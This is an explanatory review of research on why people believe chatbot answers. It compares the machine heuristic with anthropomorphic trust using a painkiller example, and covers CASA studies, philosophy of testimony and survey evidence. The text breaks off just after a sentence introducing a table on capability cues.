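# The machine heuristic and anthropomorphic trust in how people judge AI testimony

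## Two reasons to believe a chatbot

The machine heuristic and anthropomorphic trust are two explanations of why people believe what chatbots tell them. Under the first explanation, people recognise that the source is a machine and assume it has traits typical of machines, such as accuracy and impartiality. Under the second, people trust a chatbot in the way they trust one another because it resembles a person. Communication researchers, psychologists and computer scientists have tested both ideas, mostly with surveys and with experiments that change how a chatbot looks or talks. This matters in practice because chatbots still produce false answers in fluent prose, and because anyone who runs one can use it to persuade.

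Suppose someone wants to know whether ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe together. Two websites tell her, in the same words, that most healthy adults can take both at once, as long as they keep to the dose on each packet. One site shows this answer in a grey panel under a robot icon, with the heading "Automated answer". On the other, an assistant named Clara gives the answer, beginning with "I'm glad you asked before taking anything" and ending with "I hope you feel better soon".

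She might believe the grey panel much as she believes a thermometer, because it presumably looked the answer up, doesn't get tired, and has no stake in which tablets she takes. She might believe Clara more as she would believe a friend who is a pharmacist, because Clara seems to know about medicines and to want her to be well. She ends up with the same belief whether she trusts the chatbot as an instrument or as an adviser.

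The philosopher Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, draws a similar distinction based on the reader's attitude rather than the system. Someone who regards a chatbot as a testifier takes its output at face value, while someone who regards it as an instrument interprets the output first, as a person who sees a clock at 1:55:06 concludes only that it is about five to two. In practice, though, treating a chatbot as an instrument need not make anyone careful. Many people read a number off a display without thinking about its margin of error, and the machine heuristic is a claim about that habit.

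### AI testimony

Both websites offer AI testimony, which is a statement by an AI system that a person may believe because the system said it. If she reads the leaflet in the packet and believes the sentence because it is in the leaflet, her belief does not depend on the chatbot's testimony.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, sets three narrower conditions. The output must state something that can be true or false, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and the recipient must experience it as similar to a human's statement. Clara easily meets the third condition, while the grey panel meets it less clearly, although it writes in whole sentences.

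Freiman proposed a new term because most philosophers of testimony deny that a machine can testify. On the usual view, a testifier intends to tell you something, is answerable for its truth, and is the kind of thing you can properly trust, not just rely on. An article in The Conversation illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with an example. If a friend promised to water your prizewinning tulips while you were on holiday and carelessly let them die, you could rightly feel betrayed, but if an automatic sprinkler failed, you could only be disappointed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

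These arguments concern what a chatbot's output is and whether anyone ought to believe it, not how people treat it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that people find it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". Even if the philosophers are right that trust in a chatbot is a category mistake, people still make it, and it affects what they believe.

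### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any feature of a screen, voice or text from which a person can infer something about the source. The robot icon and the heading "Automated answer" are both cues. The heading is also a source label, the term researchers use for what people are told about who or what produced a message. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that takes a person from a cue to a judgment without inspecting the message itself. A person using one on the grey panel would reason that the answer comes from a machine and machines get facts right, so the answer is probably right.

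*Machine heuristic*, a paper that develops a questionnaire scale for the concept, describes it as a shortcut that people apply to automated systems and traces it to a long-standing assumption that machines perform better than people. Because people also hold less flattering beliefs about machines, Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish the positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are accurate, consistent and impartial, from the negative machine heuristic, the belief that they are mechanical, incapable of subjective judgment and unable to detect emotion.

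The robot icon can bring either list of traits to mind. A reader who asks a chatbot about a maximum dose will probably want the traits in the positive list. If she asks whether to tell her elderly mother about a diagnosis, she may see the same icon and think that a machine shouldn't answer. The same person can therefore trust machines on one question and distrust them on another, and researchers who use only one sort of question will find only one of these reactions.

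Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as personality, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A humanlike cue is a feature of design or style that resembles a person, such as a name, a voice, the word "I" or a warm tone. A reader can notice that a chatbot is named Clara without attributing any human traits to it. Anthropomorphic trust occurs when she does attribute such traits and they lead her to trust the system as she would a person. An experiment that adds a name and finds higher trust therefore shows that the name had an effect, but researchers need a further measurement to tell whether the name raised trust through anthropomorphism. Similarly, an effect of the robot icon does not by itself prove that anyone used the machine heuristic.

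Real products rarely keep the two kinds of cue apart. A typical chatbot says "I", apologises for its mistakes, and carries a notice that it is an AI. Clara's page might have "AI health assistant" in small type under the name, and a reader could then credit it with both a database's accuracy and a nurse's concern. The two explanations can also interact. Liao and Sundar report in *Chat but Verify* that conversational cues raised trust by inhibiting the negative machine heuristic, so the humanlike cues changed what people assumed about machines. Evidence for one explanation therefore does not automatically count against the other, even though the theories behind them differ more sharply than the interfaces do.

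### Four outcomes

Studies in this field often use "trust" for several different measurements. At least four need separating.

| Outcome | What a study records | In the painkiller case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated trust | A questionnaire score for the source | How far she agrees that "I trust this assistant" |
| Rated credibility | A questionnaire score for the message | How far she agrees that "this answer is accurate" |
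| Reliance | What she does with the answer | She takes both tablets, or picks the chatbot's option in a quiz |
| Changed belief | Her judgment before and after | She rates the combination 3 out of 7 for safety, then 6 |

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust, in the ordinary research sense, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores correlated with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation at r = .425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

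Trust and reliance sometimes diverge. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily anyway. Access and anonymity seem to explain much of this, since students can use a chatbot at midnight and ask questions without feeling judged. Everett and colleagues also describe people who say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes are high. Belief can also change without reliance. The woman with the headache may become convinced that the combination is safe and still take only one tablet, out of habit. Records of real conversations don't establish which of these has happened because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they preserve what users typed next but leave private beliefs and later decisions largely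 unobserved.

Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its answer when it is correct. Suppose a study shows a reader ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. If she accepts six of the wrong answers and rejects one of the correct ones, her overreliance is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and her underreliance is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

The damage from overreliance depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Iizuka's simple model of a reader who filters what she is told can be extended to this case. Suppose the chatbot is right 60% of the time. If a reader accepts 90% of its correct answers and only 10% of its wrong ones, 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%, of the beliefs she ends up with are true. Our reader also accepts 90% of the correct answers, but she accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so only 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.24), or about 69%, of hers are true. Since both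 readers accept the same share of correct answers, the difference comes entirely from overreliance.

The simple count can include wrong answers she would have given without the chatbot. If two of the six she accepted were of this kind, the chatbot swayed her on four of the remaining eight, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this objection to the traditional measure in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Researchers can address it by asking for an answer before the advice as well as after it, a method used in 20 of the 22 papers in their review. But people who have just committed themselves to an answer are in a different position from someone who opens a chatbot because she has no idea.

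With the outcomes apart, it is easier to see how a design can raise one and leave another where it was. Clara's greeting might lift rated trust from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale among people who were already going to follow the advice, and then reliance has nowhere to go. Or a design might change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm style increased agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers but did not significantly change accuracy on the same questions. That looks contradictory until one notices that each question had four options. Someone who resists the chatbot's wrong option can still choose another wrong one, so extra agreement with the chatbot need not cost a correct answer every time. (The experiments with wrong answers need a closer look than this, but the arithmetic applies to all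 of them.)

### Cognitive and affective trust

Rated trust has two parts, cognitive and affective. Cognitive trust is based on the reader's judgment that the source knows the subject and is consistently right about it. She could trust a dosage calculator in this way even if she doesn't like it. Affective trust is based on her feeling that the source cares about her, wishes her well or is close to her, and she could have it in an aunt whose medical opinions are mostly wrong.

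The machine heuristic corresponds only roughly to cognitive trust, and anthropomorphism only roughly to affective trust. A humanlike assistant that follows the question closely and answers in good prose may look more competent as well as kinder. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) built a scale to measure the two kinds of trust separately, but the two factors correlated at r = 0.78, so people who rated a system highly on one usually rated it highly on the other. Researchers also disagree about whether benevolence is affective or cognitive. A finding that a design "raised affective trust" may therefore reflect cognitive trust too, or depend on how the study classified benevolence.

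### What the evidence has to settle

It remains unclear which kind of cue has more effect, in which kind of interface, and on which of the four outcomes. The answer matters both for the danger that people accept false answers and for the danger of persuasion, where an answer may be accurate as far as it goes but its purpose is the problem. If a manufacturer of ibuprofen ran both websites, the grey panel would benefit from perceived neutrality, the belief that a source has no side in the matter, since few people suspect a lookup tool of having a motive. Clara would benefit from seeming to be on the reader's side. Either impression could keep the reader from considering persuasive intent, the aim, known or hidden, of changing the listener's mind. But discovering the manufacturer's role might affect the two impressions differently. Learning who pays for the panel directly undermines its apparent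 neutrality, whereas a reader who feels that Clara cares about her may go on feeling it.

A third possibility is that neither cue has much effect and people respond mainly to the arguments and facts in the message. The painkiller answer is sensible, includes the right condition about doses, and may match what the reader half remembered. If that is why she believes it, she is not really accepting testimony, because she would have believed the same sentence on a poster. Landrum et al. (2026) lean this way in their work on AI health advice, concluding that message design and audience characteristics may shape acceptance more than source labels alone. However, "message design" is broader than facts and arguments, since it can also include tone.

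Comparing the two websites cannot test this possibility. If 70 of every 100 readers accept the answer from the grey panel and 75 accept it from Clara, the interface accounts for the difference of five. But the 70 could result from the quality of the sentence, what people already knew, or faith in machines, and the comparison can't separate these causes. To compare the effect of the content with that of the interface, a study would have to vary the message as well, for instance by removing the condition about doses and giving no reason to think the combination safe. If acceptance then fell to 40 and 45, the change in content would have made a difference of thirty points, compared with five for the interface.

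## Theories of machine trust and social trust

### From a cue to a judgment

The machine account comes mainly from S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) tries to explain how young people decide which websites to believe. It starts from the premise that the web holds far more than anyone can check, and that the source of an item is often unclear. A friend might email you something from a newsgroup, where someone had copied it from a newspaper's website, which had taken it from a wire report. People who can't trace the source through all those steps judge by what they can see.

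Sundar's model starts with an affordance, something a technology lets people do, such as type a question or click a link. The affordance carries a cue, the cue calls up a heuristic, and the heuristic leads to a judgment of quality and so of credibility. MAIN stands for the four affordances that Sundar thought mattered most: modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. The machine heuristic belongs under agency. A heading such as "Automated answer" identifies the source as a machine, which brings to mind a rule the reader already holds.

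People apply the machine heuristic only under certain conditions. They must have the cue in mind when they make the judgment, so a heading in tiny type may have no effect. The heuristic must also come to mind easily, as it will if they use it often, and it must be relevant to the question. The effect of a robot icon therefore depends on what they ask.

Sundar drew on two older theories of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model. Both separate quick judgments based on cues from slower judgments based on the content of a message. A heuristic can guide slow judgments too. For example, a careful reader might assume that an automated system works from a drug database, and so take what it says about doses more seriously. Sundar thought that people more often apply a heuristic without noticing and, when asked why they believed a message, say only that it felt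 credible.

This makes the theory awkward to test. *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (Banks, 2024) summarizes the logic as "if stimulus, then heuristic, therefore bias" and notes that measuring a heuristic can trigger it, since asking people whether machines are accurate makes them think about accurate machines. One remedy is to prime the rule in half the participants through an unrelated task and see whether the cue then affects them more than the others. Researchers can also use the scale in *Machine heuristic* to measure how strongly each person holds the rule, but that doesn't show whether the person used it to judge a particular answer.

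Sundar had little direct evidence for the machine heuristic in 2008. He pointed to an earlier experiment in which people rated identical news stories more highly when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. He proposed the heuristic to explain that result after the fact, and qualified the explanation with "probably". Stories supposedly chosen by other users also rated well, which he attributed to a different heuristic, the bandwagon heuristic. His chapter lists many more, including novelty, coolness, authority and intrusiveness, some of which raise credibility while others lower it.

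Researchers have so many mental shortcuts to choose from that they can explain almost any result after seeing it. To test the theory, they must state beforehand which shortcut a cue will trigger and whether it will raise or lower trust. This is still difficult with chatbots. *From Affordance Cues to Satisfaction* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, starts from the argument that the same capability can make people think of both competence and rigidity.

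Sundar's model also covers humanlike cues. He expected people to see a human-looking interface as less objective, because the look weakens the machine heuristic. The look also triggers what he called the social presence heuristic, the sense of dealing with a social being instead of an object. He suggested that the two heuristics "may toggle", with the machine heuristic helping credibility for tasks like news selection and social presence helping it for emotional matters. His example of social presence was Ramona, an early online chatbot that people trusted and confided in with little or no experience of it. The model therefore allows that humanlike design can increase trust, and treats it as another cue that triggers a heuristic.

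### Cues and actions

Sundar's *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020) extended the approach to AI as HAII-TIME, a name that combines "human-AI interaction" with his earlier Theory of Interactive Media Effects. The framework has a cue route and an action route. The cue route applies much the same chain as before to how an AI system looks and what it appears to do. Sundar explains in Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence* that when an interface gives no clear cues, people fall back on past experience and their own theories about algorithms. For example, someone who was once fooled by a deepfake may then distrust a good system.

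The action route concerns what people and the system do together. Liao and Sundar's experiment, mentioned in the first section, shows how researchers can separate it from the cue route. They gave some participants only a cue that they could verify a chatbot's answer, required others to use the verification feature, and let another group choose whether to use it. In the painkiller case, the cue route might take a second, as the reader glances at the robot icon. The action route begins when she asks whether a glass of wine changes anything and sees how the system responds.

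Trust that grows through the action route need not rest on a stereotype, because the reader has watched the system work. She may still have learned little about its accuracy, since a chatbot can follow a question closely and get the pharmacology wrong. The action route also makes the machine account of trust more like the social one. People mostly ask, clarify and correct when talking with other people, so a system that does these things well may come to seem like a colleague. Sundar expected limits to such interaction, since a smart speaker that keeps asking questions stops being convenient.

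### Social rules for computers

The social account is older. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued from thirty-five studies that people treat computers and television as if they were real people and places. Their main example was politeness. People are probably kinder about a teacher's lesson when the teacher herself asks how it went than when somebody else asks. Nass and his colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way. A computer tutored experienced users, tested them and then praised its own performance. Participants rated it on the same machine, on a different machine across the room, or on paper. Those who used the same machine rated it higher than the others did, although participants firmly denied being polite to it.

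Nass and colleagues called this research "Computers Are Social Actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass explained the results by evolution, arguing that for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so people react socially by default. Doing otherwise takes effort, and people manage it less well when they are tired or busy. Their book retells a story from a US congressional hearing on television violence, where a senator asked the entertainer Shari Lewis whether she agreed with a statement made by her puppet Lamb Chop.

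Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people have the programmer in mind when they respond to a computer, which could explain the participants' politeness. They gave everyone the same interaction, but told some people that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The description changed how people responded, which it shouldn't have done if they always had the programmer in mind, so people seem to treat the computer itself as the source. This matters for persuasion because a reader who regards Clara as the source of the advice isn't thinking about the company that runs her.

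However, if the chatbot Clara asks "Was my answer helpful?", politeness alone could raise the reader's rating by a point without making her any more likely to take the tablets. Researchers who let a chatbot collect its own ratings may therefore overstate how much people trust it. They can avoid this by asking the questions somewhere else, as Nass's team did for comparison.

The politeness effect may also have faded. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as a social partner. Its explanation is that a computer that behaved socially was new to participants in the early 1990s, who used computers daily but mostly for word processing and email. The effect could fade for chatbots too as people get used to them. But chatbots are far more social than a 1990s tutoring program, and Yasseri,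 Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, still treat the early findings as a foundation, citing later studies that extend them to chatbots and virtual assistants. Both papers could be right if people respond less socially to each technology as it becomes familiar, though tests on desktop computers cannot settle that.

### Social response without belief

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained these results by mindlessness. A few social cues, such as words or a voice, prompt people to follow scripts they learned with other people, without paying attention to the signs that they are dealing with a machine. People also respond mindlessly to cues that aren't humanlike. In one of their studies, people thought a television set labelled a specialist provided better content than one labelled a generalist. They could make this judgment early,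 from the label alone, without thinking of the set as a person. The label "Automated answer" might have a similar effect.

Nass and Moon defined anthropomorphism narrowly, writing that it "involves the thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics" (quoted in Lombard and Xu, 2021, *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*). They rejected it as an explanation because their participants had no such belief.

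Suppose our reader thanks Clara for the advice about painkillers. If her response is mindless, she will say that of course software has no feelings, and then thank it again tomorrow. If she sincerely believes that Clara has a mind, she may wonder whether it is rude to close the window. Both readers thank Clara, but a notice saying "You are talking to an AI system without feelings" could change how the sincere believer acts, because it contradicts what she thinks. The other reader already knows that Clara has no feelings. Designers and regulators who rely on such notices to prevent misplaced trust assume that the trust comes from a mistaken belief, but on Nass and Moon's account it doesn't.

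Most later researchers use "anthropomorphism" more broadly, to include traits that a person attributes without reflection. Lombard and Xu call this unreflective kind mindless anthropomorphism and distinguish it from the mindful kind. They expect the mindless kind when a technology has many strong social cues, as a lifelike robot does, and the mindful kind when it has few, as when a driver names her car. They class a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike shape as "primary" cues, meaning that each can produce a social response by itself. Wording is "secondary" because its effect depends on style, and warm, informal language evokes a stronger response than cold, formal language. By this ranking, giving Clara a voice should increase social responses to her more than making her prose friendlier.

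The ranking dates from 2021, before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot, and one of its examples of language as a cue is a water bottle labelled "drink me", which offers far less than a modern chatbot does. Lombard and Xu say that responsiveness alone should be enough to trigger a social response, so a text-only chatbot may not need a voice. Some of the studies they review don't fit neatly into either kind of anthropomorphism. Participants in one laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests they noticed something odd. In another, cartoon characters made a computer seem more trustworthy but didn't make its flattery more effective.

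### When people see a person in a machine

People react to Clara differently, so their social responses can't be fully automatic. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) set out to explain why people differ. They propose three determinants of anthropomorphism, only one of which has much to do with design.

That one is elicited agent knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things, especially things that remind them of people. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), which applies the theory to robots, lists bodily likeness, voice, gestures and shared group membership as features that bring this knowledge to mind. Someone who understands how language models work can draw on that knowledge instead and might anthropomorphise less, although Reeves and Nass reported social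 responses even among technology experts.

Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what something will do, and it grows with uncertainty and with the importance of getting the prediction right. Saying that a chatbot "wants to be helpful" is an easy way to predict its next reply. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes research in which people thinking about objects showed activity in the brain areas they use to infer other people's mental states. Epley concludes that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". The brain activity shows that people use the same kind of reasoning for objects, but it doesn't show that they would say the object has a mind if asked.

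Sociality motivation is the desire for company. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) uses it to explain why people who lack social connection may be more inclined to see social qualities in an on-screen figure that presents itself as family. Clara could therefore have a large effect on a lonely reader and almost none on one who has plenty of company, a difference that an experiment reporting only the average effect would hide.

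Effectance also puts the two accounts in conflict. The positive machine heuristic depends on machines behaving consistently, so a chatbot that answers the same question differently from one day to the next should lose that kind of trust. But its unpredictability also gives people a reason to explain it in human terms, which could make it seem more like a person.

Humanlike cues don't explain trust by themselves, because people don't trust every human. A voice might remind a listener of a pharmacist or of a salesperson. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which Nass and colleagues gave computers male or female voices. The computer with the female voice seemed more familiar with love and relationships, and the one with the male voice seemed more knowledgeable about technical subjects. A humanlike cue can thus evoke a stereotype about a kind of person, just as a robot icon can evoke a stereotype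 about machines. Whether a human voice increases trust therefore depends partly on the kind of person it suggests.

The social account therefore holds only if people see something like good character in the machine. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system does its job, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. People can have moral trust in a system that has no morals, as long as they judge it as if it did. Banks showed 422 people in the United States a video of a humanoid robot and asked whether it had a mind, was capable of morality, could feel pain and was trustworthy. All the ratings correlated positively, at between .17 and .51. But nearly all the average ratings fell below the midpoint of the scale, and a general liking for the robot could produce the same correlations.

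### Instrument or speaker

Suppose the reader believes Clara and the answer is correct. Whether the reader had a good reason to believe it depends on what people rely on when they take someone's word. On an evidential view of testimony, a statement is evidence, and a listener can believe it for the same reason she can believe a thermometer reading, because it correlates with the facts. On the assurance view, a speaker vouches for what she says, and her taking responsibility for it gives the listener a reason to believe it.

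The best argument for the evidential view is that responsibility is useless without reliability. A doctor who sincerely stands behind every word but is usually wrong gives her patients no knowledge. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses cases of eavesdropping in *Learning from Words* (2008) to argue that reliability can also be enough without assurance. Someone who overhears a pharmacist telling a customer that two drugs are safe together can learn this as well as the customer does, though the pharmacist has promised the eavesdropper nothing. If so, a reliable chatbot can also give people knowledge, even if it cannot promise anything.

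However, the comparison with a thermometer sets a higher standard than it seems to. A thermometer measures one quantity and somebody has calibrated it, whereas a chatbot answers questions on nearly everything, and its false answers read just like its true ones. On the evidential view, the reader needs a reason to think that this chatbot is reliable about medicines, but the machine heuristic gives her only a belief about machines in general.

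Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) gives the classic argument for the assurance view of testimony. Ordinary evidence loses its value once we learn that someone arranged it for us to find, as when a detective discovers that a suspect's handkerchief was planted. A speaker always chooses her words so that we will believe something, yet we usually give more weight to what she openly tells us than to what she lets slip. Moran concludes that telling gives us a different kind of reason for belief, which comes from the speaker openly accepting responsibility for the truth of what she says. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker, which is why it can hurt when a friend asks to check what we have just told her.

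A chatbot may be unable to do either of these things. It has no reputation of its own to protect, and nobody can sensibly resent it. "I'm glad you asked before taking anything" sounds like an invitation to trust, but on the assurance view no one has issued it. A reader who believes the answer because she feels assured is then relying on a guarantee that doesn't exist, even if the answer is true.

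Philip Nickel offers a way around this in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013). He argues that systems which generate language can author original messages and simulate much of what speakers do. Law or convention can then assign responsibility for the machine's speech to somebody else, roughly as a press officer's statement commits the company. Nickel calls this proxy speech. It solves only part of the problem, because a company can be liable for the damage its chatbot does without vouching for each sentence. Many chatbots carry a notice that they make mistakes and that users should check important facts, which withdraws in advance the assurance that a warm tone seems to give.

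In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take a middle position. They call a machine's statements quasi-testimony, which resembles human testimony and is subject to similar standards but is not the same thing. They identify four ways machine assertion differs from human assertion: machines aren't playful or imaginative, they keep to prescripted contexts, they make different kinds of errors, and they lack moral worth. Language models have since made the first two differences look dated. Machines do still make mistakes that people wouldn't, and better performance has no obvious bearing on moral worth. Most of the remaining case against machine testimony therefore concerns the speaker's standing rather than the quality of its output.

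One can consistently hold the assurance view about people and the evidential view about chatbots. The reader may then treat answers from both the grey panel and Clara as evidence, to the extent that each is reliable. The robot icon and Clara's manner can both mislead her about how reliable the system is, but Clara's manner can also mislead her about whether anyone takes responsibility for the answer.

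### What each account predicts

The message-content account comes from the same theories of persuasion that Sundar used. In the elaboration likelihood model, people who attend to a message and evaluate it take the "central route", and the source matters less to them than the quality of the argument. This route works best for readers who care about the question and know enough to judge the answer. Someone who doesn't know how ibuprofen works can notice that advice about it mentions doses, but can't tell whether the advice is right.

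Content can also act as a cue. Sundar gives the example of a long message, which can trigger the rule that length implies strength before anyone has weighed its arguments. An experiment in which longer answers persuade more people therefore doesn't show that they evaluated the content. A study that varies the reasons has to keep length and style about the same.

The predictions below take each account on its own and assume a factual question, such as the one about painkillers. They also assume that the designer doesn't change the facts or arguments, except where she exposes an error. Under the social account, a label's effect depends on whether people respond mindlessly, since someone who does so already knows that she is talking to a machine. The machine account's prediction about persuasive intent relies on perceived neutrality, which some researchers think lowers people's resistance to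 a machine.

| What the designer does | Machine account | Social account | Message-content account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the source label from a person to a machine | Belief rises, because people expect machines to be accurate and impartial. On a question about feelings it falls. | Belief falls if the label makes the source seem less like a person. It hardly changes if the response is mindless and the humanlike cues remain. | Belief stays the same, because the message is the same. |
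| Adds a voice or a warm tone | Belief falls, because the source seems less like a machine. On a question about feelings it may rise. | Belief rises if the cue suggests a competent or caring person, and rises most among people who want company. | Belief stays the same unless the new style makes the reasons clearer. |
| Exposes an error | Belief in later answers falls sharply, because the error breaks the rule that machines are accurate. | Belief falls only a little if the error looks like an honest mistake, and a lot if it looks careless or dishonest. | Belief in the wrong answer falls. People judge later answers on their own merits. |
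| Reveals persuasive intent | Belief falls, because the source no longer seems neutral. | Belief falls if people feel betrayed, and survives if they still think the chatbot is on their side. | Belief changes little where the arguments are good, and falls where a closer look shows that they are weak. |

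## Surveys of the beliefs that go with trust in AI

The predictions above concern what happens when a designer changes an AI system. Survey researchers usually leave the system as it is, ask people what they believe about machines and how much they trust them, and check whether the answers are correlated. This is a weaker test than an experiment, but it can cover the chatbots people really use and show whether the beliefs behind each account are common.

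### Measuring the machine heuristic

Yang and Sundar built the scale in *Machine heuristic* from three surveys. They first asked 270 people open-ended questions, then wrote questionnaire items based on the answers and their own definition of the concept. Another 448 people rated the items, and the researchers looked for groups of items that the same person tended to rate similarly. They checked the grouping with another 411 people, because a grouping found in one set of answers may be partly due to chance.

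From the responses of these 1,129 people, the researchers arrived at seven items and six sets of words for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The seven items reflect the machine heuristic, so someone who holds it strongly should tend to agree with all of them. The sets of words are components that together make up the belief, much as income and education make up social status, so a person might think machines are fair but not expert. Because "rigid" and "superfluous" are negative, even people who expect machines to perform well may not see them entirely favorably.

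A person with a high score tends to assume that machines do better than people, but she may not trust a particular chatbot. She might trust calculators and autopilots but think a language model is too unpredictable to count as the same kind of machine. A high score isn't a sign of gullibility either, since machines do beat people at many tasks. In an experiment described later, Ballot and colleagues examine whether high scorers also change their beliefs more.

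Researchers can also measure how strongly people hold the social account's central belief, that intelligent machines can be social. J. W. Hong published a questionnaire for this in 2024, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Machines As Social Entities (MASE)* (2025). Someone could score high on both scales, because people can believe that machines are both accurate and social.

### Distrust of people

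Distrust of other people may lead people to trust machines. In Molina and Sundar's study of content moderation (deciding which posts a platform should remove), users who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. Fear of AI, political ideology and how heavily people used technology also helped predict whether they applied the positive or the negative machine heuristic.

Content moderation is a favourable case for this idea because people have an obvious reason to worry about a human moderator's political opinions. They have less reason to worry that a pharmacist will take sides when answering a question about painkillers.

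Molina and Sundar frame the positive machine heuristic as a comparison with humans, so distrust of people can raise agreement with it without raising trust in a chatbot. Suppose two people both rate machines 5 out of 7 for accuracy, but one rates humans 6 and the other rates them 3. Only the second person will agree that machines are more accurate than humans.

The same difficulty affects *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025). Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. For each one, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose an adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. In one group of nine situations, which included factual questions, they chose the chatbot 74% of the time.

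The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict who would choose the chatbot in three situations where it was popular. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that people who distrust other people rely instead on an AI that seems more neutral or competent. But students had to choose something, and those who trusted no priest, peer or adult had only the two machines left, so they may have chosen the chatbot by elimination.

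The models also predicted poorly. ROC-AUC, a standard measure, is the chance that a model ranks a student who chose the chatbot above one who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The three models averaged 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63, and their scores varied widely from one test to the next. The researchers emphasize average precision, on which the models scored between 0.86 and 0.88. But that measure rises with the share of students who chose the chatbot, so even a random ranking scores well when most students chose it.

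Lack of an alternative could produce a similar pattern even among people who don't distrust doctors. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI health information among Americans without regular access to care, who may trust doctors but have none to ask.

### The same people over time

Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, asked whether it matters if people see AI as a tool or as a social actor. They surveyed 618 active users of conversational AI, and 485 people took part in the fourth wave. Klein and Utz explained in a conference talk that the survey is part of a project with six waves in one year.

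Within each wave, how people saw the AI was linked to how credible they found it. Their enjoyment of using the AI and its perceived intelligence statistically mediated this link, as did social presence in the first wave. Klein and Utz found no similar mediation for whether people mainly typed or spoke to the AI, which is a little surprising if a voice is as strong a social cue as Lombard and Xu think.

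The chain appeared when the researchers compared different people in the same wave, but not when they compared the same person over time.

Suppose Rosa sees her chatbot as a companion, enjoys using it and rates its credibility 6 out of 7 in all four waves. Tom sees his as a tool, enjoys it less and rates it 4 each time. Across the two of them, seeing a chatbot as a companion goes with rating it more credible. But neither of them ever changes, so nothing in their answers suggests that Tom's rating would rise if he came to see his chatbot as a companion. Their answers may differ just because Rosa is more enthusiastic about most things.

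Klein and Utz used a statistical model that removes each person's usual level and examines only departures from it. They tested whether people who see the AI as more of a social actor than they usually do later enjoy it more than usual, and then find it more credible than usual. The model did not support this chain in either direction of change. This matters for cause and effect because a designer can only change how a given user sees a chatbot, and differences between users don't show what that change would do.

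A causal effect could still exist. Survey waves weeks or months apart would miss an effect that appears within minutes and soon fades, and participants' views barely changed over a year, which left little variation to study. More than a fifth of the original participants were also missing by the fourth wave, and those who stayed may have been the more satisfied users.

In *Communicative AI as Extended Mind*, Utz used the same panel to test whether people who saw AI as a social actor had less confidence in their own thinking than people who saw it as a tool. She expected that they would, but found no significant difference.

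### Intelligence, goodwill and advice

A single trust score may not show which kind of trust a person has. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguished trust in an assistant's ability (it is competent), integrity (it is honest and principled) and benevolence (it has the user's interests in mind). In July 2026 they showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. They randomly assigned participants to a panel that offered one function or three, with or without a short explanation of its output. Participants then rated how intelligent the assistant seemed, how much it felt like a person and how much they trusted it.

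The table shows how strong each link is when the other belief is held constant. For example, among people who found the assistant equally intelligent, those who scored one standard deviation higher on anthropomorphism scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on benevolence.

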